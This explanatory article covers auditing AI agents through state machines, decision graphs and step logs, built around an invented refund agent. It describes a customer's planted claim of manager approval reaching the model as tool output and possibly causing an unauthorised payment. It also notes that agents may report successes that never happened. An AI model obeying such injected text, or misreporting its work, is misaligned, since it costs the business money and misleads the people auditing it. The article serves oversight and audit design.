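# Explaining and auditing AI agents through state machines, decision graphs and step logs

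## Agents, states, graphs and traces

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools over several steps. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to take in text and produce more. Tools let it do more than produce text, such as issue a refund through a shop's payment system, so whoever runs the agent needs to find out afterwards why it took an action and whether the action was right. One way to make this easier is to run the agent inside a state machine or a graph, so that every action belongs to a named step, and record the steps.

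The word "agent" is still loosely defined. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, wrote to the US government that the term "does not yet have a rigorous, settled definition". Its working description was AI systems that determine what actions to take and then take them. Anthropic was replying to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In that request, the US standards institute describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. "Agentic AI" is a wider term, which the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* applies to several coordinated agents that split up a long task and work with little supervision.

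### The harness and the loop

The scaffolding, also called the harness, is the ordinary program around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and moves it from step to step. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the agent and the harness. A model is a function from a context c (the input) to an output y, so that y = LM(c). An agent is the whole process around one or more such calls, including the feedback from tools and the choice to continue or stop. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its state, when checks run and when the run may end.

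These choices affect how often an agent succeeds. Pan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Its success rate was 36.0% with a code harness that an automated method had produced using a different model, and 57.3% when it was given the same policy as written instructions. So when an agent goes wrong, the fault may lie in the program around the model. That program can also be hard to read. One coding agent's harness had 60,100 tokens of code across 68 files, but Pan and colleagues could write out its policy in 2,900 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

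In its older uses in software testing and machine learning, "harness" usually means a program that runs a system from outside and measures the result. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, reserves "agent harness" for a layer that acts during the task, and requires four things of it: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. The control is required because a model that hits an obstacle may report a success that never happened. A harness can catch this by checking the real state of the files or the bank account.

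Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one turn of the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. For an agent at a shop's help desk, the same cycle would go like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, and the model produces a response.
3. The response is either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to look up an order by its number.
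4. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until a final message comes out.

In this cycle, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, and other software executes it. The model receives a description of the tool and the result of the call, but not the tool's code. This makes the model's actions easy to record, because they all pass through ordinary code, which can log them. However, some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, so the shop's program can determine what ran only from the response.

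The prompt can also be recorded. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so the old prompt is normally an exact prefix of the new one. A copy of the request therefore shows nearly everything the model was given, but some items are encrypted. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that includes an encrypted part, which the harness can store but not read.

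### State machines and acyclic graphs

A state machine names each step an agent takes. In a bare loop, the steps have no names and the seventh model call has the same form as the third, so a reader has to work out from the text what each call was for.

The idea of a state comes from older engineering. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, call the state of a system "a summary of the past", meaning that it encodes everything in the system's history that still affects how the system will react. In their example, a counter in a parking garage can work out the next number from the number of cars now inside, without a record of which cars came in or when. A finite state machine has a finite set of such states, is in exactly one of them at any moment, and moves between them in response to inputs.

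Tripakis (2019), in *Formal System Modeling*, writes the machine as six parts, (I, O, S, s₀, δ, λ). For a garage with M spaces, starting empty and handling one car at a time, they are:

| Part | Meaning | In the garage |
|---|---|---|
| I | inputs | a car arrives; a car departs |
| O | outputs | the number on the display |
| S | states | 0, 1, 2, ..., M |
| s₀ | start state | 0 |
| δ : S × I → S | transition function: from the present state and an input to the next state | an arrival adds 1, a departure subtracts 1 |
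| λ | output function | show the new count |

The output function λ depends only on the state in a Moore machine (λ : S → O), and on both the state and the input in a Mealy machine (λ : S × I → O). The garage counter is a Mealy machine because the number it shows depends on the old count and on whether a car has just entered or left.

Agents often use quantities such as risk scores, which can take any value in a range, so a separate state for each value would be impractical. An extended state machine keeps these quantities in variables and puts guards on its transitions. A guard is a condition that must hold before the machine can make the transition, such as "pay only if the score is below 0.30". Tripakis points out that extended machines generally have infinitely many states, and that questions such as whether a run can ever reach a given state become undecidable in most cases, meaning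 that no general procedure answers them. But a graph with a handful of steps and one threshold is still small enough to check by hand.

An agent's control graph consists of the steps it can be in and the permitted moves between them. Each named step is a node, which may hold plain code, a model call, a tool call or another agent. In *StateFlow*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply the formal definition of a state machine to language models, with the accumulated text of the run in place of the input. The name of the node is then no longer the whole state in Lee and Seshia's sense, because the text also affects what the agent does next. Two runs at the same node can go different ways because the model has received different text.

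The other common form is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows leads back to its starting node. The nodes can therefore always be arranged in a line so that every arrow points forward. This structure suits a plan of dependent tasks. If an arrow from one task to another means that the first must finish before the second starts, the line is a valid order of work. Two tasks with no path between them can run at the same time, whereas a simple state machine is in only one state at a time.

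Acyclic graphs are poorly suited to retries. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes an assistant for photonics questions that rates its own confidence, searches online if the rating is too low, and then rates itself again, for up to five attempts. The arrow back to the rating step creates a cycle, so an acyclic graph cannot contain it. A designer could copy the two steps once for each attempt, which works for a limit of five but soon becomes clumsy at higher limits. The record of a run has no cycles even when the control graph loops, because each visit to a node gets its own entry, in order of time.

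### Records, explanations and audits

Logs, traces and provenance graphs are three kinds of record with similar names. A log is any series of entries that software writes as events occur, and the log of a busy service mixes entries from hundreds of runs. A trace is the ordered record of one run: the nodes entered, the inputs and outputs, the tool calls and the moves between nodes. A provenance graph links the data, steps and actors of a run by typed relations such as "used" and "generated". A trace can show that the agent fetched a document at 10:02 and sent a payment at 10:03, while a provenance graph can also record any link between the two events.

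It is easy to infer too much from that extra link. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, distinguishes what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. A correct final answer does not show that the run was sound, since an agent can reach one through an unjustified tool call or from irrelevant evidence.

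Explaining a decision and auditing it are different tasks, though both start from the trace. Explaining it means identifying what led to the result and what would have led to a different one. Auditing it means checking it against rules and evidence to establish whether the agent had permission, the required checks ran, and the documents support the claim.

A decision can pass an audit even when its explanation reveals a mistake. Anthropic's letter gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete the past month's emails and those that a certain person sent. The user means the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes everything that meets either. An audit of permissions finds nothing wrong, because the agent was allowed to delete mail. The explanation shows that the agent mistakenly took the request as a union instead of an intersection. Conversely, a clerk may explain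 a payment fully and truthfully even though it breaks the rules.

### An invented refund

The following case is invented. A shop uses an agent to handle refund claims, and its control graph has six nodes.

| Node | What happens there | Next |
|---|---|---|
| intake | the harness receives the claim | lookup_order |
| lookup_order | a tool call fetches the order and its notes | assess_risk |
| assess_risk | the harness records a risk score, a number that estimates how likely or how serious harm is | decide |
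| decide | a model call judges whether the claim is eligible and gives a reason | issue_refund or human_review |
| issue_refund | a tool call pays the customer | end |
| human_review | an employee takes over the claim | end |

The graph is acyclic as it stands, though a rule that repeated lookup_order after a failed search would put a loop in it. Only one node offers a choice of moves. At "decide" a guard sends the run to issue_refund if

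answer = eligible and risk score < 0.30,

and to human_review otherwise.

A customer claims a refund of 480 dollars and types in the order notes that a manager has approved it. The model call in "decide" returns "eligible", with damage to the item as the reason. The recorded risk score is 0.20. Both of the guard's conditions are met, so the harness pays the refund without any employee seeing the claim. The shop later finds that the claim was against its policy.

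No part of the software crashed, and the guard worked as written. The sentence in the notes is an obvious possible cause of the "eligible" answer. The notes reached the model as tool output, and Anthropic warns in its letter that an agent cannot reliably tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden in it. The customer wrote a statement, not a command, but it reached the model the same way. Still, its presence in the prompt does not prove that it affected the answer. The item may have been damaged, and the model might have answered "eligible" without the sentence.

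This system is about as easy to audit as agents get. The model gives a single verdict and the harness does the rest, whereas many agents also let the model choose the order of the steps. De Macedo would hesitate to call the system an agent, because it is close to a fixed pipeline, which fails the first of the four conditions. An auditor still has three questions, which need different kinds of evidence: what triggered the payment; what in the prompt shaped the answer "eligible" (the damage, the sentence about the manager, or something else); and whether the damage, which the model gave as its reason, was the real reason.

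## How a control graph fixes and exposes the path of a run

A control graph fixes the path of a run because the harness makes only the moves in the graph. It exposes the path because the harness makes each move itself and can log the move and the condition it tested. How much a reader learns from the log depends on who or what chose each move and how much happens inside each node.

### One step at a time

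LangGraph, a widely used framework from the company LangChain, is a good example of the machinery. Its documentation, LangChain's *Graph API*, describes a graph as state, nodes and edges. The state is a set of named slots that nodes read and update. In the refund agent, one pass through "decide" would go like this:

1. The harness enters the node and hands it the state: the claim, the order with its notes, and the risk score of 0.20.
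2. The node's code builds a prompt from the state and calls the model, which returns "eligible" and a reason.
3. The node returns both as an update, and the harness merges them into the state.
4. The harness tests the guard against the new state. The answer is "eligible" and 0.20 is below 0.30, so the guard holds.
5. The harness moves to issue_refund. The run ends when no node is left to run.

Each slot has its own rule, called a reducer, for merging new values. By default, the new value replaces the old one. If the shop's graph sent some claims back to assess_risk for a second score, that score would replace the first. The final state would not show that the score had changed, and only a record of each step would keep both scores.

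LangGraph saves the state between steps, so if a run stops halfway through a node and later resumes, the node's code starts again from its first line. If issue_refund pays the customer and then crashes, a retry would pay the customer twice unless the payment request carries a key that lets the payment system recognise a repeat. Developers can save the results of single operations inside a node, but they have to set this up for each one.

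### Loops, parallel branches and nested agents

Every loop in a control graph needs an edge that leads out of it. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent whose "verify" step always led back to its "analyze" step. Each step was sound on its own, but no edge led out of the pair, and a single run cost $47,000 when a bounded run should have cost less than $50. Harnesses usually cap the number of steps as well, but LangGraph's default cap of 10,007 rounds does little to limit spending when every round calls a model.

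Parallel branches run in the same round, and the harness merges their updates afterwards. A trace lists the branches in order of time, but neither depended on the other, so readers can't infer cause from that order. Merging can also lose data. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which parallel workers wrote to one slot that had no rule for combining values, and one result silently overwrote the other. If the shop ran two fraud checks in parallel and they returned 0.20 and 0.70, the same fault could leave the guard with only the 0.20, while the path would look normal.

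A node can also contain a whole graph or another agent. The outer path then shows a single entry for work that may have taken hundreds of steps, so a reader also needs the inner trace. Some faults appear only when the two graphs are combined, such as when the inner graph requires an input that the outer graph never supplies.

The graph exists before any run, so software can check it first. Chen and colleagues collected 783 reports of faulty workflows from 13 frameworks and found that about a quarter of the faults were visible in the nodes and edges alone. The rest depended on how a node or slot behaves, for instance how it merges values. Their checker adds labels for such behaviour to the graph. It found 84% of the faults in a test set of 135 workflows, while the frameworks' own validators found none of them.

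### Who chooses the next step

**Code tests a guard.** The refund agent works this way, and anyone can recompute its guard from the recorded values. The path does not show how the model arrived at "eligible". Code made the move, but once the score was below 0.30, the model's answer decided whether the shop paid, because any other answer would have sent the claim to an employee.

The photonics assistant that Bhavsar and colleagues built depends on its model even more. Its guard compares the model's rating of its own confidence with a threshold of 0.75, so the test is exact but only as reliable as that rating.

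**The model picks from listed moves.** Here, the model in the refund agent's "decide" step would return "issue_refund" or "human_review", and the harness would check only that the name is on the list. The recorded path would be the same as before, but the 0.30 threshold would now be a sentence in the prompt, and the path could not show whether the model had applied it.

The model can also propose several moves at once. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, asked models for a complete route from a fault back to normal operation in each of 180 randomly generated state machines with 4 to 25 states. A checker rejected routes with forbidden moves and prompted the model again. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced a valid route every time within five further prompts. A route counted as valid if the state machine permitted it, so a valid route may not be the right repair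 for a real plant.

**The model writes a task graph and the harness executes it.** In *GraphFlow* (2026), the agent selects, writes or edits a graph and launches it. The harness then runs the graph, calling a model only at nodes that specify it. A reader can compare the graph with what ran, but can't see why the model chose that graph, because it made the choice inside the call that wrote it. A model could write a refund graph with no risk assessment, and the harness would execute it as written. The omission would be visible in the graph, and a check could catch it before any money moved.

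**The model acts in a free loop.** *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) counted this design in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects. Many production systems now use explicit graphs instead, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The path of a run in a free loop is a list of model calls and tool calls. If a refund agent in such a loop looked up the order and paid, the trace would not show that the risk assessment was missing, because no graph required one. A reader would have to know the shop's policy to notice the omission.

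Wei also objects that a model in a loop can rewrite its plan partway through, after which nobody can tell which plan governed which action. This slightly overstates the problem, because a harness that stores every request would still have the old plan, though a reader would have to judge which plan the model was following at each point. Wei proposes a task graph that stays fixed until the harness issues a new numbered version. When a step fails, the harness must first retry it, then patch the graph locally, and only then ask for a new plan. The paper presents only the design, with no implementation or experiments.

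The boundaries between these designs are blurry. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that a program can prompt the model for the next stage and branch on the reply. An auditor therefore needs to know both that code tested each value in a guard and where that value came from.

### StateFlow

StateFlow, by Wu and colleagues, is an early formal statement of the idea for language models. Its machine has six parts, ⟨S, s₀, F, δ, Γ, Ω⟩. S, s₀ and δ are the states, start state and transition function, as in the garage counter, and F is the set of final states. Γ is the set of possible messages, and a history h is a list of them. Ω is a set of output functions. Each output function ω takes the history and returns a new message, and may be a model call, a tool call or a fixed prompt.

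On entering a state s, the harness runs that state's output functions in order, and each one extends the history:

h ← h + ω(h).

It then chooses the next state from the present one and the history:

s ← δ(s, h).

The run stops at a final state or after a maximum number of transitions. The transition function δ can be a coded guard, such as a search for the string "Error", or a model call that checks whether the problem is solved.

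For database questions, Wu and colleagues used the states Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. Init always lists the tables. A failed command leads to Error, and a successful query leads to Verify, where the model checks its own result. They tested the method on 1,034 database questions, 200 tasks in a command-line shell and 134 household tasks in a text game.

They compared it mainly with two ways of prompting. In ReAct, the model uses one long prompt throughout and alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. In Plan & Solve, it writes a plan and then carries it out. The table gives success rates and the total cost of model calls in dollars.

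| Task and model | ReAct | Plan & Solve | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-3.5 | 50.7% (17.70) | 47.7% (2.38) | 63.7% (3.82) |
| Database, GPT-4 | 60.2% (147) | 56.2% (44.70) | 69.3% (36.00) |
| Shell, GPT-3.5 | 32.5% (3.28) | 23.5% (0.74) | 36.0% (0.63) |
| Shell, GPT-4 | 31.5% (20.40) | 20.5% (9.59) | 39.0% (5.02) |
| Household, GPT-3.5 | 55.5% (6.60) | not tested | 83.3% (2.60) |

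These models are long out of date, and the graph does not account for all of the improvement. On the database questions, much of the saving came from shorter prompts, since the ReAct prompt had 2,043 tokens and the longest StateFlow instruction had 400. Wu and colleagues also rewrote the ReAct prompt to describe roughly the same procedure as the state machine. With GPT-3.5, this change alone produced about half of the total gain, raising success to 57.7%, but with GPT-4 it lowered success slightly.

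The named states also helped with diagnosis. Most of the household tasks that StateFlow failed ended in the state "Pick", where the agent looks for an object and takes it. Wu and colleagues had to read the runs to learn why. The model had invented a location for the object, taken the wrong object, or gone back and forth between the same places.

### Two later systems

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) follows StateFlow in an agent that builds engineering simulations. The agent generates operations for one step of a plan, verifies them, refines them if a check fails, and can consult an engineer. To leave a state, the model calls a tool with the name of the next state, and the harness accepts the name only if the state machine allows that move.

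In StateFlow the history keeps growing. MarkovSim discards its own history at most transitions and builds a new prompt from the current state, the plan for the current step and an inventory of the simulation so far. States began with about 11,000 tokens of context, even in a run of 1,144 model calls. The known form of the prompt at the start of each state makes a reviewer's work easier, but the model can still read other files while it is in the state.

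Sixteen of 18 runs came within 10% of the reference value, with another AI system playing the engineer. Both failed runs followed permitted paths. In one, a stress value with the wrong sign passed the agent's checks and the review. Eight other faults also passed the checks of the step where they arose and were found only in later steps. Lei and colleagues did not run the agent without its state machine, so their results do not show how much the machine contributed.

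*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) is closer in subject to the refund agent but gives the model more freedom. It automates customer-care procedures for sellers at the Indian online shop Flipkart. The procedure is indented text ("if its blocked: check block reason"). A model reads it together with the record of the run and writes the next action. A second program compares the model's output with a list of known actions and selects the most similar one. If an action repeats more than twice, the harness ends the run.

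This graph-like procedure is part of the prompt, and the harness does not check whether each move follows it. In 220 synthetic sessions with 1,221 steps, GPT-3.5 chose the expected step 56.5% of the time and GPT-4o mini 97.8%, which still leaves about 27 wrong steps. If the procedure were in code, the model could still misread a customer's reply but could not skip a check. The log records the action that the similarity search selected, which may differ from what the model wrote, so an auditor also needs the model's original output.

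### When the graph has no state for what happens

A graph drawn in advance contains only the situations its designer thought of. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent meets a situation outside its graph. The agent had to work out which objects switch on a device, and whether the device needs all of them or any one of them. After the agent had succeeded a few times, the rule changed without notice.

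In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran 50 times in each of three setups. The first had no graph. The second had a graph of four states for exploring, combining, evaluating and verifying. The third added monitors to this graph, in which a smaller model scored the evidence that, for example, a rule had stopped working. If the score was high enough, the harness added a new state to the graph and notified the agent.

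The fixed graph had mixed effects. Among runs where the agent saw evidence of the new rule, accuracy was 73% without a graph and 94% with the fixed graph. But the agent with the fixed graph was more likely to set off the change and then submit the old answer without testing again. This happened in 28% of its runs, compared with 14% without a graph and 6% with monitors. Across all runs, accuracy was 70% without a graph, 68% with the fixed graph, and 90% with monitors.

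This only partly supports the objection to fixed graphs, because the designers had also written the monitors in advance, including one for exactly this kind of change. A fixed graph with a fifth state might have done as well. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their approach keeps the graph small until the evidence shows that it needs more states. When the device worked only 70% of the time, a monitor for randomness usually fired, but accuracy did not improve.

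They also argue that monitors make a run easier to audit, because the log records the step at which the agent's framework changed. The agent with monitors adapted successfully only after the relevant monitor had fired, but this doesn't show that the monitor caused the adaptation. The monitor read the agent's recent messages, so it may have fired because the agent had already noticed the change. The agent without a graph also adapted in 22 of 30 runs, and it had no monitor.

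A graph that changes during a run also needs a record of its versions, even if only developers change it. A paused LangGraph run resumes with its saved state on whatever graph is current, so a refund that waits a week for an employee may start under one set of rules and finish under another.

### How much to put inside one node

The refund agent makes its whole judgment in one node. A finer graph could have one node that checks the photographs of the damage and another that looks up the manager's approval in the shop's own records. The path would then show whether the approval was real, and the agent could not accept the customer's sentence in the notes as a substitute. The designer would have to define more states and moves, and provide a route for claims that fit none of them. Finer graphs do not always cost more to run. When Wu and colleagues split up the states of their household agent,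 its success rate rose to 88.8% and its cost fell by 15%.

At the other extreme, a node may run any shell command. MarkovSim's agents have such a tool in every state, and *LLM-as-Code* leaves the model free to use any tool inside a node. The label "Generation" then shows what the step was for, but the agent could have deleted a folder or sent data elsewhere without leaving the node, and the path would be the same. A log of the commands would help, but the reader would then have to follow a free loop again, though a shorter one.

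A reasonable compromise is to give separate nodes to the actions that are hard to undo and to the checks that must come before them, and let the model choose its own steps in between. This works only if no other node can perform the same actions. For example, if the "decide" node could reach the payment system through a shell, the model could issue a refund without passing the guard in front of issue_refund.

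### What MYCIN could not explain

Putting every decision into code removes the model's hidden choices but leaves another gap, which researchers found long before language models. MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised doctors on infections by applying if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained itself. When it asked whether an infection had begun in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program printed the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established and the conclusion it would draw. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that this conclusion served.

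HOW worked in the other direction, letting the doctor ask how MYCIN had established a condition. MYCIN listed the rules that had led to the condition, or replied "You said so" if the doctor had entered the fact. To produce these answers, it kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each and why any had failed. The feature grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*.

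William Clancey, who worked on these explanations, later tried to use the rules to teach medical students. In 1983 he reported that they were not enough. His example, which he discusses at length in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule, but the program did not contain the reason for it. Doctors who followed such rules often could not give the reasons either.

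The order of MYCIN's questions was also hard to explain. MYCIN tried rules in the order people had entered them. As a result, it might ask about alcoholism before steroids, and a student could mistake that order for medical strategy. The order of conditions within a rule often did reflect an expert's strategy, but MYCIN had no record of this and could not explain it to a student.

The refund agent's trace has the same gap. It shows that the guard compared 0.20 with 0.30 and let the claim through, but not why the shop chose 0.30 or why a claim of 480 dollars needed no further check. The path of a fully coded graph shows which rules fired, and a reader can't tell from it whether those rules were right.

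The shop could write its reasons next to each rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to regard such reasons as "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers understand and improve a rule but do not prove it correct. If the shop had noted that customers rarely cheated on claims scoring below 0.30, an auditor would still have to check that against the shop's past claims.

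## What is logged at each step and how the log names the trigger

A record that the refund agent went from "decide" to issue_refund shows the order of two steps, but not why the harness chose payment over human review. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) lists the minimum a record needs when a model's output decides which branch a program takes: the model version, the state it received, the rule or threshold that turned its output into a choice, and the branch that followed. If the model gives probabilities, its confidence may belong in the record too. The review covers scientific computing, where such a branch might decide which chemical compounds get a compute-intensive simulation. An agent that pays out money also needs a record of its tool calls, its permissions and the time of each step.

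### The fields of a step record

| Field | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Run and step number | which run the entry belongs to, and its place in the order |
| Node | what the step was for |
| Preceding node or outside event | where the run came from |
| Guard and the values it tested | why the harness made this move and no other |
| State before and after | what the step changed |
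| Exact model input and output | what the model received and what it returned |
| Model version and settings | which model answered, and how to repeat the call |
| Tool arguments and result | what the agent did outside the harness, and what came back |
| Versions of the graph and policy | which rules applied at the time |
| Approvals | who permitted the action, and what exactly they permitted |
| Start and end time | how long the step took, and whether an approval had expired |

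The trigger of a step is the event, guard or node output that made the harness start it. The arrival of a claim triggers intake. The end of intake triggers lookup_order, because that is the only next step in the graph. The guard triggers issue_refund. If a log stores only the preceding node, a reader can tell why lookup_order ran but not why issue_refund did.

The harness should log a guard's values at the moment it tests them, because a later step may overwrite the state. It should also log every value in the guard, including any that the code doesn't check. In most programming languages, a test of the form "A and B" stops if A is false. If the model had answered "not eligible", the code would not have checked the risk score, and the log might not show whether the score alone would have sent the claim to an employee. Rounding can also make a log misleading. If a guard requires a score below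 0.30, a score of 0.2996 passes, but logging it as 0.30 makes the result look like a software fault.

The model's input here means the finished text that the harness sent. Storing a template and its values takes less space, but they may not reproduce that text if someone later edits the template or if the harness shortened a long order history before sending it. Even with the exact text and model version, a second call can give a different answer. Alnasir's list of things a repeat may depend on includes the model's weights, the preparation of its input, random seeds and the numerical behaviour of the hardware. A shop that rents its model from a provider can record few of these.

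### The record of the payment

For the 480-dollar refund, the entry for the payment step could look like this:

```
run             R-2207
step            5
node            issue_refund
preceded by     step 4 (decide)
trigger         guard held: answer = eligible and risk score < 0.30
values tested   answer = eligible (from step 4)
                risk score = 0.20 (from step 3)
state before    refund status = none
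state after     refund status = paid
model call      none in this step
tool            payments.refund
arguments       order 5531, 480.00 USD, request key R-2207-5
result          accepted, payment P-90418
graph version   14
policy version  2026-03
approval        none
started         2026-06-02 10:03:07 UTC
finished        2026-06-02 10:03:08 UTC
```

The entry shows which steps supplied the guard's two values. The entry for step 4 contains the model's version, its answer and its full prompt, which includes the customer's sentence about the manager.

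The approval field is empty because the harness received no approval from the shop's own systems. The harness should fill this field only from a source that customers cannot write to. The field would also be empty if a manager had approved the claim by telephone, so it does not prove that the customer lied.

### Checkpoints and streams in LangGraph

LangGraph calls each saved snapshot of the state a checkpoint. LangChain documents four pieces of metadata for each checkpoint: a source (one of four possible values), a step number, the IDs of parent checkpoints and the ID of the run that created it.

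| Source | How the checkpoint arose |
|---|---|
| input | someone started the graph with new input |
| loop | the graph ran a step |
| update | someone changed the state manually |
| fork | the software copied another checkpoint |

An auditor should look for the source "update" first. If an employee changed a claim's risk score from 0.70 to 0.20 by hand, the guard condition would be met and the path would look normal, but the logged source would reveal the change. The metadata has no field for who made the change or why, so the company would have to record that itself.

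Step numbers start at -1 for the first input and reach 0 with the first checkpoint from inside the loop. When one graph runs inside another, a reader can use the parent IDs to get from an inner graph's checkpoint to the matching one in the outer graph. The parent IDs map a namespace, which identifies one of the nested graphs, to a checkpoint of that graph.

A reader has to compare two checkpoints to find out what a node changed. LangGraph also reports on a run in several streams as it happens. The update stream gives each node's name and the values it returned. The task stream has one entry when a node starts and another when it finishes. According to LangChain's reference page *metadata*, task entries since version 1.2 can include the node's name and the step number, under the same keys as in the stream of the model's messages. A reader can then match the model's text to the node that produced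 it, if the shop's program saved both streams.

LangChain's examples of these keys do not include a trigger. In the 2025 versions of LangGraph, a separate field of the task entry recorded the trigger as a list of the internal channels whose new values had started the node. For the payment, the list would contain a channel with a name like "branch:to:issue_refund". The name shows that a branch led to the payment, but not the rule or the values behind it. The simplest fix is to have the code in "decide" test the guard itself and write the rule, the values and the result into the state, so that the next checkpoint contains them.

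### Spans in OpenTelemetry

Each framework logs in its own format, which makes its records hard to combine with those of other systems, such as a payment system. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that gives these records a common format. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's name, start time, end time and a set of named values called attributes. A span can have a parent, usually the span of the operation that called it, and the spans under one root make up a trace.

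OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets names for what models and agents do. "Chat" is a model call, "execute_tool" a tool call and "invoke_agent" a run of an agent. "Invoke_workflow" is a process that coordinates several agents or other operations. The refund run might produce this tree:

```
invoke_agent refund_agent
├── execute_tool lookup_order
├── chat (the model call in "decide")
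└── execute_tool issue_refund
```

The risk assessment is missing from the log because assess_risk is ordinary code and none of the standard operations covers it. The payment's parent is the whole agent, although the guard after "decide" triggered it. The timestamps show that the payment followed the model call, but a reader would have to guess that a guard ran between them. Frameworks also differ in how they label the same structure. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, only software that can reliably tell a workflow from an agent should emit a workflow span, so a coordinating process may appear as "invoke_workflow" in one framework and "invoke_agent" in another.

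Planning is hard to find in such a tree. Krishnachaitanyakc (2026), in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, gives the example of a research agent that makes a model call, two tool calls and another model call, and gets the answer wrong. The fix depends on whether the plan was bad or a tool returned old data, but the tree doesn't show whether the first model call was planning, reasoning or an attempt at an answer. The proposal puts the planning call inside a separate span, named "plan", which records its duration and errors. Software should create this span only where a framework has an explicit planning phase, so the planning of an agent without such a phase would still be logged as ordinary model calls.

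#### Message content

By default, these spans omit the text that the model read and wrote. They can contain the model's name, its settings and the number of tokens, but the messages, standing instructions and tool definitions are "opt-in", so software records them only if someone turns this on. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that captured prompts to offer a way to turn the capture off, giving privacy as the first reason.

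In the refund case, the default would omit the most important evidence. The trace might show that the model received 1,900 tokens, but not that one sentence among them mentioned a manager. Even with content recording turned on, the trace may not contain an exact copy, because OpenTelemetry allows software to filter or shorten the messages.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest a compromise in which the full text goes into an encrypted or access-restricted store and the step record contains only a pointer to it and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text almost certainly changes the code. A reviewer with access can therefore check that the stored prompt is the one the record refers to.

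#### The state of the conventions

These conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in 2026, and the old page, *Moved*, now contains only a notice of the move. By June, OpenTelemetry had published no release in the new repository. In August, TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, described the new conventions as still in "Development" and listed planning among the agent operations. Field names may change again, so each log should include the version of the conventions it follows.

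OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes that moved. They include separate attributes for the model a program requested and the model that replied (for example, "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613"), as well as an agent's version and a workflow's name. The list has no attribute for a graph node or a guard. In 2025 a developer called nadeemc2 proposed attributes for a node's identifier, type (such as "decision" or "tool_call") and parent, but the list does not include them.

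*OpenInference*, a separate convention from the monitoring-tools company Arize, does have fields for a node's identifier, name and parent node. Software can use these fields to draw the path of a run. OpenTelemetry also lets developers add their own attributes to any span. The shop could record its nodes and guard values in such attributes, but other companies' tools would not be able to interpret them.

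### Joint starts, retries, resumed runs and sub-agents

Suppose the shop runs two fraud checks in parallel and "decide" waits for both. One finishes at 10:02:04 and the other at 10:02:09. If a log entry can list only one preceding node, it will probably list the later check, but "decide" needed the earlier one just as much. The entry should list both checks and the rule for joining them. If the rule were "start when either finishes", the first check alone would have triggered "decide", and the second might have had no effect on the decision.

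A span has only one parent, and *OpenInference* has one field for the parent node. OpenTelemetry spans can also link to any number of other spans, which better suits a step that several others trigger together, but the harness has to write those links. In the 2025 versions of LangGraph, the name of the channel for a declared join includes every branch the join waits for.

Each retry needs its own entry, with an attempt number and the reason for trying again. If the payment system pays the 480 dollars but its reply gets lost, the harness times out, and the log should record the result of that attempt as "unknown". A log that records it as "failed", or keeps only the successful second attempt, hides a possible double payment. The log should also count how many times the harness has acted on each approval, as Shah and Kathrotia propose, so a reviewer can see if one approval covered two payments.

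When a model call is repeated, text the agent has discarded can still affect the answer, because the model's server may cache the results of processing earlier text to save work. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which an agent abandoned a branch of its work but the server kept the cache. The discarded text was absent from the next request, yet it changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly on servers that keep a session open after the agent abandons a branch. There, even a complete copy of the request may omit something that affected the answer. Logging an identifier for the cache would help, but some commercial providers hide the state of their caches.

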